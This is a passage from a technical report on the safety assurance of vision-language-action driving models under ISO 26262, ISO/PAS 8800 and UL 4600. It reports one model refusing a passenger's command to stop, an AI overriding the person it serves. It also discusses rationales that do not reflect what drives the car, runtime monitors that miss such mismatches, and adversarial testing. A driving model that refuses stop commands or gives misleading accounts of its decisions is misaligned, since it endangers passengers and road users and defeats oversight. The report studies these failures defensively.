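The architecture step is meant to catch unnecessary complexity, hidden dependencies and missing error handling. It works well around the VLA, where engineers decide what reads the text and what happens when it arrives late. It is much less useful inside the network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate input branches for different sensors, so that the model can continue if one sensor fails. However, the branches feed a single shared network, and an error there would affect all of them. The proposal is a concept without experiments, and it leaves verifying independence to future work.

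Unit design divides software into small pieces that a person can understand and test separately. The function that converts Alpamayo's accelerations and curvatures into positions is one such piece. Engineers can write down the formula, inspect the code and test it with a few known curves. A single weight in the network has no comparable meaning. The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units in neural networks, which suggests that the choice of unit isn't obvious.

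Developers could instead treat the weights as calibration data, like an engine's idle speed, since Part 6 already has rules for data that changes what software does. But nobody can state a safe range for each of ten billion weights, as an engineer can for idle speed, because the effect of one weight depends on the others.

### Why one image covers all the code

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Engineers use it to find untested code and code that serves no requirement. For example, a program might contain the line "if a person is ahead and the speed is above 20 km/h, brake". *Statement coverage* requires a test that reaches the braking command. *Branch coverage* also requires a test in which the car doesn't brake. The strictest measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires tests showing that the person and the speed can each change the outcome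 independently.

A neural network runs almost the same multiplications for every image. One photograph of an empty car park may therefore give nearly full statement coverage of the code that runs the network, although it tests nothing about pedestrians. Engineers could treat each part of the network that switches on or off as a branch. It would probably be easy to test both states of each part, but 1,000 such parts have about 10^301 combinations, too many to test.

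ISO/PAS 8800 relies more on coverage of the input space, meaning the scenes and images the model is supposed to handle. According to Hawkins, it keeps Part 6's methods for deriving tests: analysing requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. For the pedestrian requirement, a boundary test would place a person 1.4 metres from the lane, and a tester guessing likely errors might add a person holding an umbrella. Each test needs a pass/fail criterion.

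Reading the rationales can't replace code inspection, which Salay and Czarnecki's second obstacle rules out. A reviewer could object to the logic of "slow down for the parked car", as a programmer objects to a faulty line of code. But the rationale, unlike the code, may not cause the behaviour, so the reviewer is only reviewing test results.

### Integration testing

Integration testing is meant to catch parts that work alone but not together, for instance because one program sends metres and another expects centimetres. It works well for the connections around a VLA. If someone swaps the left and right cameras, the model may produce fluent rationales about the wrong side of the road, and a simple integration test would reveal the swap.

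Testers have less to check inside the model. Alpamayo's path decoder reads the KV cache, but testers can't compare the cached numbers with a specification because their meaning isn't specified. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test each AI component that can run alone, and then the integrated system.

They also have to evaluate differences between the development computers and the one in the car, which may round numbers differently or store the weights less precisely. Alpamayo often seems to choose between words with similar probabilities, so rounding alone could change its text in many scenes. A test that requires identical text would fail even when the change is harmless. It is more informative to compare the fixed statements and to check that the paths match within a tolerance.

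### A model bought from elsewhere

A carmaker might use a model that another company trained. Feakins and colleagues distinguish *upstream* assurance, which concerns a general-purpose model and how its maker developed it, from *downstream* assurance, which concerns that model in a particular vehicle. The carmaker has to make the downstream argument, but the model's maker holds much of the evidence: where the data came from, what the training rewarded and which tests the model failed. Downloading the weights doesn't provide this evidence. Without training records, a carmaker can't tell whether unfaithful text results from a mistake like Google's misdirected penalty.

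ISO 26262 allows developers to qualify existing components, but Ward (2024) notes in *Developments in ISO 26262* that this route was designed for historical uses and that companies now want to include complex software such as Linux. ISO/PAS 8926 addresses existing software that was not developed according to ISO 26262. In ISO's draft, the software's class depends on uncertainty about how it was developed, which makes systematic faults more likely, and on its complexity, which makes them harder to find. The class determines whether ordinary qualification is enough or developers must do more. An organisation can also set an upper limit on complexity, beyond which using the software is "not recommended".

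How complex a language model appears depends heavily on the measure. The draft mentions the number of lines of code and *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts independent routes through the code. A language model looks simple by both measures, because the program that multiplies its matrices is short and almost all the complexity is in the weights. The draft also permits qualitative judgement, and a reasonable judge would put a model with billions of weights near or above the limit.

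Developers must also show that unused functions don't interfere with safety. They can leave unused parts out of an operating system when they build it, but they can't remove a language model's tendency to refuse requests this way. In the Talk2Drive test, that tendency led one model to refuse a command to stop.

Office conversations with a model are poor evidence of how it will handle a pedestrian at the kerb, though a supplier might argue that millions of people already use it. ISO 26262 does accept some arguments from past use, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes. A carmaker that can't obtain the upstream evidence by contract would do better to give the model only safety requirements that another part of the car can also meet.

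### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

Feakins and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections. One of them, "Alignment of intention", takes up about one page of the final draft's more than 100 pages. The table lists the five methods that Feakins and colleagues found in the document. The driving examples are not from either source.

| Method | Example for a driving model | Main difficulty |
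|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Try to persuade the car to cross a red light | Finds only the tricks that testers try |
| Ethical framework | Decide how to weigh a passenger's hurry against a cyclist's safety | Gives reasons, but no test result |
| Value specification | Write "always obey a command to stop" in the model's instructions | The model may not follow it |
| Reward modelling | Train the model on people's ratings of its behaviour | Expensive, and usually open only to the model's maker |
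| Robustness testing | Repeat a command with noise and different wording | Needs a well-defined task |

ISO's definition of value alignment combines human values with the intent that people expect of the system, and the two can conflict. A passenger who says "stop here" on a level crossing wants the car to stop, but it should clear the tracks first. It would therefore be dangerous to require the model to obey every stop command, or to let it decide freely when to refuse. Developers need to list the exceptions, which turns a vague question about values into requirements they can test. The five methods may help them find exceptions but don't determine what the exceptions should be.

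### When a bit flips

Radiation, unstable voltage or ageing can change a stored 0 to a 1. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves such random hardware faults to ISO 26262. In conventional software, a flipped bit often causes a crash or an impossible value that a safety mechanism can detect, but a language model may continue to write fluent text after a bit flips.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by at most 0.1%, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn 0.02 into 1,311. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three language models and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by up to about five percentage points. That average probably combines many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones.

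They also found that, in tasks with long answers, faults in stored weights did more damage than faults in a single calculation. In a driving model, a faulty calculation might spoil one plan, but a new plan would replace it a tenth of a second later. A damaged weight would affect every plan until the computer reloads the weight.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, varied the share of flipped bits from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. At low rates, most corrupted answers were grammatical but illogical. At high rates, the models produced nonsense. This suggests that low rates are more dangerous for a rationale, because software can easily recognise the nonsense produced at high rates.

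However, the evidence at the lowest flip rates is weak. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so at one flip per trillion bits, only about one trial in eight would contain any flipped bit. Many of the "illogical" answers at that rate are probably the models' ordinary mistakes. The single-bit experiments by Huang and colleagues are better evidence that small faults matter. Neither group tested a driving model or measured a path.

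Error-correcting memory repairs many single-bit flips, but Huang and colleagues note that not every part of a graphics processor has full protection. One low-overhead remedy they propose is to generate the first word twice and compare the results. That could suit Alpamayo, whose rationales often begin with the manoeuvre, such as "keep", "stop" or "nudge". It would catch a faulty calculation but not a damaged weight, which would probably produce the same wrong word twice. To detect damaged weights, the car could regularly compare their checksum with the original value and reload the weights if the two differ. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that replacing the damaged parts from a clean copy fully restored a model's accuracy.

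### What to test again after an update

When engineers change one function in ordinary software, they can trace what depends on it and retest those parts. Retraining a model can change every weight, so developers can't assume that any behaviour has stayed the same. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on apparently harmless data changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

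The Alpamayo models show how an update can invalidate a safety argument. Injected sentences about braking barely changed R1's path, so a developer might have argued that false text hardly matters. That argument would fail for version 1.5, which responded much more strongly.

ISO's final draft has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. The table applies the idea to a VLA and is not from ISO.

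| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Any text and any path | All tests of the model, including text replacement |
| New instructions or vocabulary | Any text, and paths that depend on it | The same tests, even though the weights are unchanged |
| New computer or less precise weights | Close choices between words; timing | Scene-by-scene comparison, timing and hardware-fault tests |
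| Corrected ordinary code | The function and whatever uses it | Part 6 unit and integration tests |

An update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones. Suppose the old model failed in 30 of 3,000 encounters and the new one fails in 24, including 20 that the old model handled. Developers should compare the two versions scene by scene to find these new failures. They also need new scenes for each update, because once they have added a failed test to the training data, passing it shows little about similar scenes.

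### What an independent reviewer can examine

ISO 26262 requires *confirmation reviews*, in which someone other than the author checks important safety documents. The ASIL determines how independent the reviewer must be. At ASIL D, the reviewer must be independent of the department responsible for the document in management, resources and authority to release the product. ISO/PAS 8800 extends independence to the data. In Hawkins' example, people who didn't develop the model create the dataset used to verify it.

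A reviewer can check much of the development work, even though they can't judge ten billion weights by reading them. For the pedestrian requirement, they could ask where the 99.9% came from and whether the test encounters were separate. If a random sample of 300 training texts had no missing PERSON AHEAD, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%. They could check the training configuration to see whether any reward or penalty reached the rationale by mistake. They could also choose twenty scenes that the developers haven't seen and repeat the text-replacement test on them.

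Ward warns that some companies treat ISO 26262 as a list of boxes to tick. A report of 100% coverage is easy to produce for the code that runs a neural network, so the reviewer should ask which scenes the tests used. The reviewer should also check that the checksum of the weights in the car matches the one in the test report, since a late retraining could otherwise put an untested model on the road.

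## What could catch or contain faulty reasoning while driving?

Even careful reviewers and testers won't find every scene that a driving model misinterprets, so developers can add protection that works while the car is driving. They can install a monitor that compares the planned path with the rationale, train the planner to follow its stated decision, or add a separate safety envelope that keeps the car at a safe distance from other road users without using the model's text. These designs contain different failures, and only the envelope has a realistic chance of earning credit under ISO 26262.

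### Checking the path against the rationale

Yu and colleagues tested three monitors that check whether Alpamayo 1.5's path carries out the manoeuvre in its rationale.

- **Rule-based:** a program translates the text into standard actions with a dictionary of 200 phrases, and the path with thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every stated action appears in the path, in order.
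- **Raw path:** a second AI model, the *judge*, reads the rationale and a list of the path's positions and speeds at intervals of 0.8 seconds. It scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- **Lane-aware:** the judge also receives the path's distance from the centre of the lane, calculated from a detailed map.

One of their examples shows why a monitor needs to account for the lane. The model wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the raw-path monitor raised an alarm. But the road curved to the right. Relative to the lane centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left. The lane-aware monitor accepted the path because this was a 1.5-metre nudge to the left, as stated. The same effect may explain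 much of the poor left-right agreement that Manalu and colleagues found for this model.

The researchers tested the monitors on the 100 rationales that annotators had judged reliable. In 26 of these cases the path didn't match the text, and in 9 the path was unsafe. F1 combines the share of mismatches that a monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

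| Monitor and judge | F1 for mismatches | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe paths (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Raw path, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
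| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |

Lane information helped every judge. With it, the small Qwen model did better than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it, so better evidence may improve a monitor more than a larger judge would. The judges still had no measurements of other road users, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was "keeping distance". Qwen rejected one such path because the car accelerated slightly, although annotators considered the path consistent and safe.

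### Two alarms a second

The best monitor raised false alarms on 18 of 91 safe paths, or 20%. At ten plans per second, that rate would produce about two false alarms every second. The benchmark can't show whether the rate would hold in ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues selected its scenes for variety and one long mismatch can cause many alarms in a row. But even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than 70 false alarms an hour, far too many if each one made the car brake.

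A better judge would do little to reduce this number, because text and path disagree much more often than the path is dangerous. Of the 18 false alarms, 14 were real but harmless mismatches, and only 4 were mistakes about consistency. A perfect consistency monitor would have raised 19 false alarms, because 19 of the safe paths contradicted their text.

Developers can make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms. If only the lowest score raises an alarm, 88% of the best monitor's alarms are real mismatches, but it finds only 27% of all mismatches. Developers can also wait for two alarms in a row. In a test with Qwen as the judge, this increased the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a loose one for logging plans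 for later review. They tested only recorded plans, so nobody knows yet whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

The monitor also missed two of the nine unsafe paths, because both matched their rationales and there was no mismatch to find. The test left out eight other unsafe paths in the benchmark that had unreliable rationales, but a monitor in a car would receive such rationales too. With those eight included, the best monitor would have flagged between 7 and 15 of the 17 unsafe paths (41% to 88%), depending on how many of the eight it flagged. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, all with reliable rationales, it flagged 7.

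### Can 7 of 9 count as diagnostic coverage?

ISO 26262 uses *diagnostic coverage* to measure how much a safety mechanism catches. Microchip defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. If a sensor has a failure rate of 100 FIT and the mechanism covers 90% of it, 10 FIT remain. A Chinese-language blog post, *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*, gives the standard's bands as 60% for low coverage, 90% for medium and 99% for high.

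Seven of nine is 78%, which would fall between low and medium. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 97%, so the true figure could be below the low band or close to the high one. To support 90% with 95% confidence, testers would need 29 unsafe paths with an alarm on every one, and to support 99% they would need 299. At the benchmark's rate of 17 unsafe paths in 150, finding 299 would mean examining about 2,600 plans.

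More data would not make the comparison valid, because ISO defined the bands for hardware. In the first edition, ISO (2011) put the annex on diagnostic coverage in the hardware part and marked it as informative, meaning that it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO also explains in Part 10 that an ASIL is mainly about systematic safety and that its numerical targets concern random hardware failures.

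A worn-out sensor can fail on any street, so an average over many failures is meaningful, but a driving model's errors depend on the scene. A monitor with 78% coverage might miss about one unsafe path in five everywhere, or it might miss every unsafe path at one junction, leaving a taxi that passes there twenty times a day with almost no protection at that spot.

### How quickly must a monitor react?

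An alarm has to be timely as well as correct. Safety mechanisms must detect a fault and react within what ISO 26262 calls the *fault tolerant time interval*. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they usually have to judge when the hazardous event begins. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires developers to divide the interval among the parts of the system but gives very little guidance on how.

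A misread scene isn't a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, but it creates the same kind of deadline. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the car has to begin full braking within 1.3 seconds of the first step into the lane. Here is one way to divide that time for a monitor with the fast judge, Jev 1.14:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The model finishes a plan based on older images | 0.10 s |
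| It makes a plan from images that show the step | 0.10 s |
| The judge checks the plan (95% of checks take no longer) | 0.16 s |
| The monitor waits for a second alarm | 0.10 s |
| Left for the brakes and everything else | 0.84 s |

A monitor using Jev could be fast enough. Jev takes only a tenth of a second because it returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing an answer. But it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe paths, more than twice as many as the best judge.

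The more accurate judges are much too slow. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres, well past the pedestrian, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash checks one plan, and 424 metres while Qwen does. Yu and colleagues couldn't time Claude Opus 5.5, but it generated an average of 391 word fragments per check, so it would have to generate about 3,900 a second to keep up with ten plans a second. The measured times exclude preparing the lane information, but those for Jev and DeepSeek include sending data over a network, which a computer in the car would avoid.

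Yu and colleagues point out that checking every plan may be unnecessary, because successive plans mostly cover the same few seconds. Skipping some checks could work for a lane change on a motorway, but it doesn't help when the vehicle must react to a pedestrian within 1.3 seconds.

### A planner that obeys its own decision

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, try to prevent mismatches instead of detecting them. Their driving model works in three steps:

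1. The language part chooses one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and adds a number, as in "stop within 16 metres".
2. A lookup table, the *Maneuver Bank*, turns the decision and the number into a code.
3. The planner generates the path from this code and its own processing of the scene.

Even with this structure, the planner, like Alpamayo's path decoder, could learn to rely on the images and ignore the code, because the training recordings from the CARLA simulator contain only one response to each scene. The researchers therefore added alternatives. If the recorded car slowed down, a program also calculated how the car would have moved along the same route if it had stopped, kept its speed or accelerated. The program removed alternatives that would have caused a collision or broken certain traffic rules. The planner then had to learn several paths for the same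 images, and only the code indicated which one to produce.

A fixed rule checks the result. If Φ(a) is the decision that the rule reads from path a, and d is the stated decision, the goal is

Φ(a) = d

The rule labels a path "stop" if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, it labels the path "slow down" if the speed falls by more than 1 metre per second, "accelerate" if it rises by more than 1 metre per second, and "keep speed" in all other cases.

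Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted its planned path in 1.8% of cases, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it is based on. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the safety benefit. Commit2Drive's figure comes from ten simulated routes and MindDrive's from the full benchmark of 220, and many of MindDrive's contradictions were between keeping speed and accelerating. Counting only contradictions about whether to yield (stop or slow down) lowers MindDrive's figure to 19.8% and Commit2Drive's to 0.8%, which is still a large improvement. In one of MindDrive's failures, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but the car accelerated and hit a pedestrian.

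The researchers also replaced the decision and kept the images. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision in at least 99% of cases, and MindDrive's in 27% to 30%. Following a replaced decision is much stronger evidence than agreement, because it shows that the decision determines the path. It doesn't show that the model's stated reasons for its decision are the real ones.

The car's actual movement is less predictable. Over the next 2.5 seconds, it differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of cases, because the model keeps replanning and may reach a different decision. A passenger who reads "slow down" would often see the car do something else. The planner also follows decisions about speed only, so a false "nudge left" is outside its scope.

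Zhang and colleagues say that the planner has learned to obey the commitment but that nothing guarantees it will. They mention that the fixed rule could run in the car and reject any path that breaks the commitment, but they didn't use it this way in their results. Such a check would be far simpler than the monitors for Alpamayo. The rule-based monitor there did badly largely because it had to interpret free text and judge movements relative to the lane. This check would avoid both problems because there are only four permitted decisions, all about speed.

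Commit2Drive is still a research model. It successfully completed 55.9% of the routes. MindDrive completed 46.6% when the Commit2Drive team tested it, and 55.1% in its own published results. Commit2Drive takes about 260 milliseconds to produce each plan, so it makes fewer than four plans a second.

A planner that reliably follows the language part's decisions also follows the wrong ones. If the language part misses a pedestrian and chooses "keep speed", the car keeps its speed. The model rules out keeping speed or accelerating at a red light, but on the road this rule depends on the model's own perception detecting the light. The collision check used in training can't run while driving, because it needs a recording of what the other road users did next.

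Zhang and colleagues also let simple rules replace the language-based decision, for example by ordering a stop when a collision is close. On the ten routes, the driving score fell from 53.1 to 51.6. This drop is too small to count as harm, because the researchers estimate that scores vary by about one point between runs on the full benchmark, which implies nearly five points on ten routes. The planner obeyed these rules without retraining, so developers could use the same connection for an independent safety function. The emergency stop would then depend on the planner, so connecting the safety function directly to the brakes would be safer.

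### An envelope that ignores the text

A safety envelope is a limit on the car's movement that another program enforces, whatever the driving model plans. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Yu and colleagues describe it as a set of formal constraints on motion. Its basic rule for following another vehicle is that the gap must never be smaller than

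d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car could accelerate during that time. The car then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead may brake at up to B. The first three terms are the distance the car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping.

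Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 6 and B is 8. The minimum gap is about 14 metres. For something stationary in the lane, w is zero and the gap rises to about 26 metres. RSS has further rules for sideways distance and for pedestrians, but this simple version is enough to handle the person who steps into the lane 30 metres ahead. The car reaches the 26-metre limit 0.3 seconds later, and the envelope triggers braking even if the reasoning contains the words "road is clear".

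The envelope depends on its assumptions, though. On a wet road the car may not be able to brake at 6 metres per second squared, so the developers would have to lower b and accept larger gaps. The envelope also has to detect the person. If it gets its list of road users from the VLA, it will fail in the same scenes as the VLA.

Yu and colleagues also tested a much simpler monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm whenever another road user is inside the area that the car could reach within two seconds. It did worse than the lane-aware monitors, flagging 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and raising false alarms on 33 of the 91 safe ones. This result is weak evidence about RSS, because the simple monitor ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead and requires a gap of 28 metres at 50 km/h, twice the RSS distance in the example. It also can't detect a path that leads into a kerb. The researchers call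 it a simple reference point and expect stronger monitors of this kind to find more unsafe paths.

The table applies the three designs to four hypothetical failures. It assumes that the envelope has its own sensors.

| Failure | Monitor of text and path | Obedient planner | Distance envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text says "yield to the cyclist", but the path doesn't slow down | Can raise an alarm | Rarely produces such a path | Brakes when the gap becomes too small |
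| The text says "the road is clear", and the path leads towards a pedestrian | Accepts it | Carries it out | Brakes if it detects the person |
| The text invents a speed bump, and the car stops | Accepts it | Carries it out | Does nothing, because stopping breaks no distance rule |
| The text calls a red light green, and the car drives on | Accepts it | Carries it out, unless its perception reports the red light | Reacts only when another road user comes too close |

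None of the designs reliably contains the failures in the last two rows. A distance envelope prevents many collisions, but it doesn't account for traffic lights or for stopping without a reason. Developers need additional functions for these cases, such as a separate traffic-light detector.

### When may two weaker elements replace one strong one?

Adding an envelope could also let developers use ASIL decomposition to reduce what they have to prove about the VLA, provided the envelope and the VLA have what ISO calls "sufficient independence". According to the anonymous engineering notes *ASIL Decomposition*, an ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, or C and A. The earlier example of a pedestrian detector at ASIL D and a VLA under ordinary quality management is also permitted. ISO still requires confirmation measures at the level of the original safety goal.

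*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that developers could verify to, for example, ASIL B. It argues that the monitor provides the necessary diagnostic coverage. But if the ASIL D requirement is split between the two and the monitor has only ASIL B, the AI component needs ASIL B too, and developers don't yet know how to show that for a VLA. A VLA without any ASIL would have to be paired with a component that meets ASIL D on its own.

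According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each element must also be able to achieve the safety goal independently. If the elements aren't sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original ASIL. Developers check this independence with a *dependent failure analysis*, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for single events or causes that could defeat it.

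Suppose the VLA makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours and the envelope fails to stop one in 1,000 such plans. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. But if low sun causes a tenth of the dangerous plans and always makes the envelope fail too, one gets through at least every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. These failures meet Ansys's definition of dependent failures because their joint probability isn't the simple product of their separate probabilities.

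The same calculation shows why redundancy is attractive under ISO 21448. Testing the whole car against a limit of one event per million hours takes about three million event-free hours of driving. If the VLA and the envelope fail independently, about 3,000 hours for the VLA and 2,995 successful tests of the envelope would give roughly the same result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 discusses redundancy as a way to reduce testing, and warns about a related method that neglecting dependencies can make the result invalid. For example, if the testers staged all 2,995 tests in good light, they would never discover the problem with low sun.

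Strictly speaking, ASIL decomposition doesn't cover a camera blinded by low sun, because the camera is working as built and ISO excludes nominal performance from Part 9, which contains the rules for decomposition. The paper SAE lists as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such technological shortcomings. Developers of a vision-language-action (VLA) model would have to do the same, because most of its dangerous errors will probably be of this kind.

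### Can a monitor that reads the text be independent?

A monitor that compares Alpamayo's text with its path fails the test for decomposition, whether or not it is independent. Its only information about the pedestrian is what the model writes, so it can't achieve the goal of braking in time for a person. Running the monitor on a separate computer would protect it from the VLA's hardware faults, but it would still receive the VLA's mistakes as input.

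The experiments show this dependence directly. Of the 24 unsafe paths with reliable rationales, 7 agreed with their text. Rationales that overlook a hazard should make this worse through the undetected loss of a safety mechanism described earlier.

In a *Simplex* architecture, a simple safety layer that engineers can verify protects the car from faults in a complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that the safety layer can use machine learning outputs and keep its guarantee, provided the outputs come from functions, such as a separate lane detector, that are independent of the one it protects against. A VLA's rationale doesn't meet this condition when the safety layer is guarding against faults in the VLA's path, so the proof doesn't support a monitor that relies on the rationale.

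The shared network in the design by Kirchner and colleagues causes a similar difficulty because it blends the signals before any answer exists. They compare it to hardware voting, but a voting circuit can reject one of several separate answers.

A language model that has its own camera and never reads the VLA's text is a harder case. The definition of decomposition doesn't exclude it, but the two models may have learned from similar pictures, and both may stop for the traffic lights on the back of a lorry. Developers can measure how often the models fail together. If each fails in 100 of 1,000 test scenes and their failures are independent, both should fail in about 10 of the same scenes. If both fail in 60, their failures aren't independent, even if different companies made the models.

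Even an independent second language model would have to meet ASIL D if the VLA has no ASIL, and developers would face the same problems with requirements, design and testing that led them to add a monitor. A distance rule like that of RSS fits on one line, and engineers can check it by hand. The sensors it relies on are harder to verify, but developers can at least give them a narrow task, such as detecting any solid object in the lane.

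Developers can still use a monitor that reads the text, as long as they claim no ASIL credit for it. It could request a new plan or save the scene for engineers to examine. Developers should be careful about letting it brake, because a monitor that raises two false alarms a second could stop the car in front of a lorry. It should also be unable to release the brakes once the envelope has applied them.

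## What would a safety case have to show?

A developer who has measured how often a model's rationales are false and added a separate safety envelope still has to explain, in a safety case, why the whole car is safe enough. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the US standard for autonomous products, UL 4600, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

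A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car brakes in time for a person entering its lane". Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree, with "the vehicle is acceptably safe" at the top and test reports at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common notation for these trees, claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions".

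### What UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0 add

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but no template for writing one. The core of the standard is a long list of points a case should address, graded from mandatory to recommended, and pitfalls to avoid. The scope text, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

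UL 4600 addresses the vehicle's overall risk, so a developer can use it for a VLA without first settling whether a false sentence is a fault or an insufficiency. The developer also defines "safe" and could choose a weak definition. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set a minimum for automated trucks that cross state lines. According to UL Standards & Engagement, manufacturers would need a safety case showing that such a truck is at least as safe as one without automation.

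Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a method for making a safety case's argument more rigorous. It aims to make each step deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This often requires a *side claim*. For example, "we have dealt with hazards A, B and C" establishes safety only together with "there are no other hazards". Developers also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. "All the test drives were on motorways" weakens the evidence for a claim about cities, and "the car hit a pedestrian in one test" contradicts the claim directly. Developers must answer each defeater or record it as a doubt they have knowingly accepted.

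Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

w = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. Suppose the claim is that a model's path follows the meaning of its text. If this is true, the text and the driving might agree in 95% of scenes. But ORION's text and driving also agreed most of the time, although its path ignored what the words meant. If agreement has a probability of 85% when the claim is false, w is only 0.06. In a replacement test, suppose the path shortens for "stop" and lengthens for "accelerate" with a probability of 90% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false. Then w is 0.8. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers.

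Reviewers may disagree about which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' ratings of 75 AI-generated defeaters for an adaptive cruise control. The reviewers gave the stated reason for doubt the same rating in 56% of cases, compared with 57% expected by chance. They agreed more on which part of the safety case was in doubt. The ratings covered how specific and reasonable the wording was, so they don't show that the reviewers would disagree about whether the car is safe. Still, a developer shouldn't let a single reviewer dismiss a defeater.

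### An argument with unfinished goals

Feakins and colleagues drew a safety argument for a car that a language model helps to control. At the top, G0 places the model in a particular vehicle and use. G1 concerns one hazardous event, delayed steering, and splits into two causes:

- **Value misalignment (G2):** the developers have to choose a suitable model, evaluate it and add guardrails. These steps rest on ISO/PAS 8800.
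- **Latency (G3):** the developers have to control delays through the choice of computer and model, and through continuous testing. This branch rests on ISO 21448.

Feakins and colleagues mark several goals as incomplete. G2.6, on evaluation and fine-tuning, is incomplete because the models they tested made errors when turning speech into driving commands. G2.7 is incomplete because it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. The latency goal, its subgoal G3.1 and the proposed solution are incomplete because most of the models were too slow.

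The evidence for G2.6 also shows how hard it is to define a correct answer. The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases. When a researcher said "Please speed up", the program and all four models chose a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues call the figures agreement rates rather than measures of correctness, which a safety case would need.

Delayed steering also doesn't cover some of Feakins and colleagues' own results. The model that refused to stop created a braking problem, which needs a separate branch under G1. A false rationale that delays braking for a pedestrian also needs its own branch. Adding these branches would be consistent with their approach, since they intend the pattern to be reusable for other failures.

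In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two more patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They applied them to SimLingo, a driving model that can follow spoken-style commands. Their hazard analysis lists commentary on the driving scene as one of SimLingo's five functions, but their detailed arguments cover only instructions, and they leave explainability to future work. Both groups deal mainly with what people tell the car, but a safety case for written reasoning also has to cover what the model writes.

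### A claim tree for written reasoning

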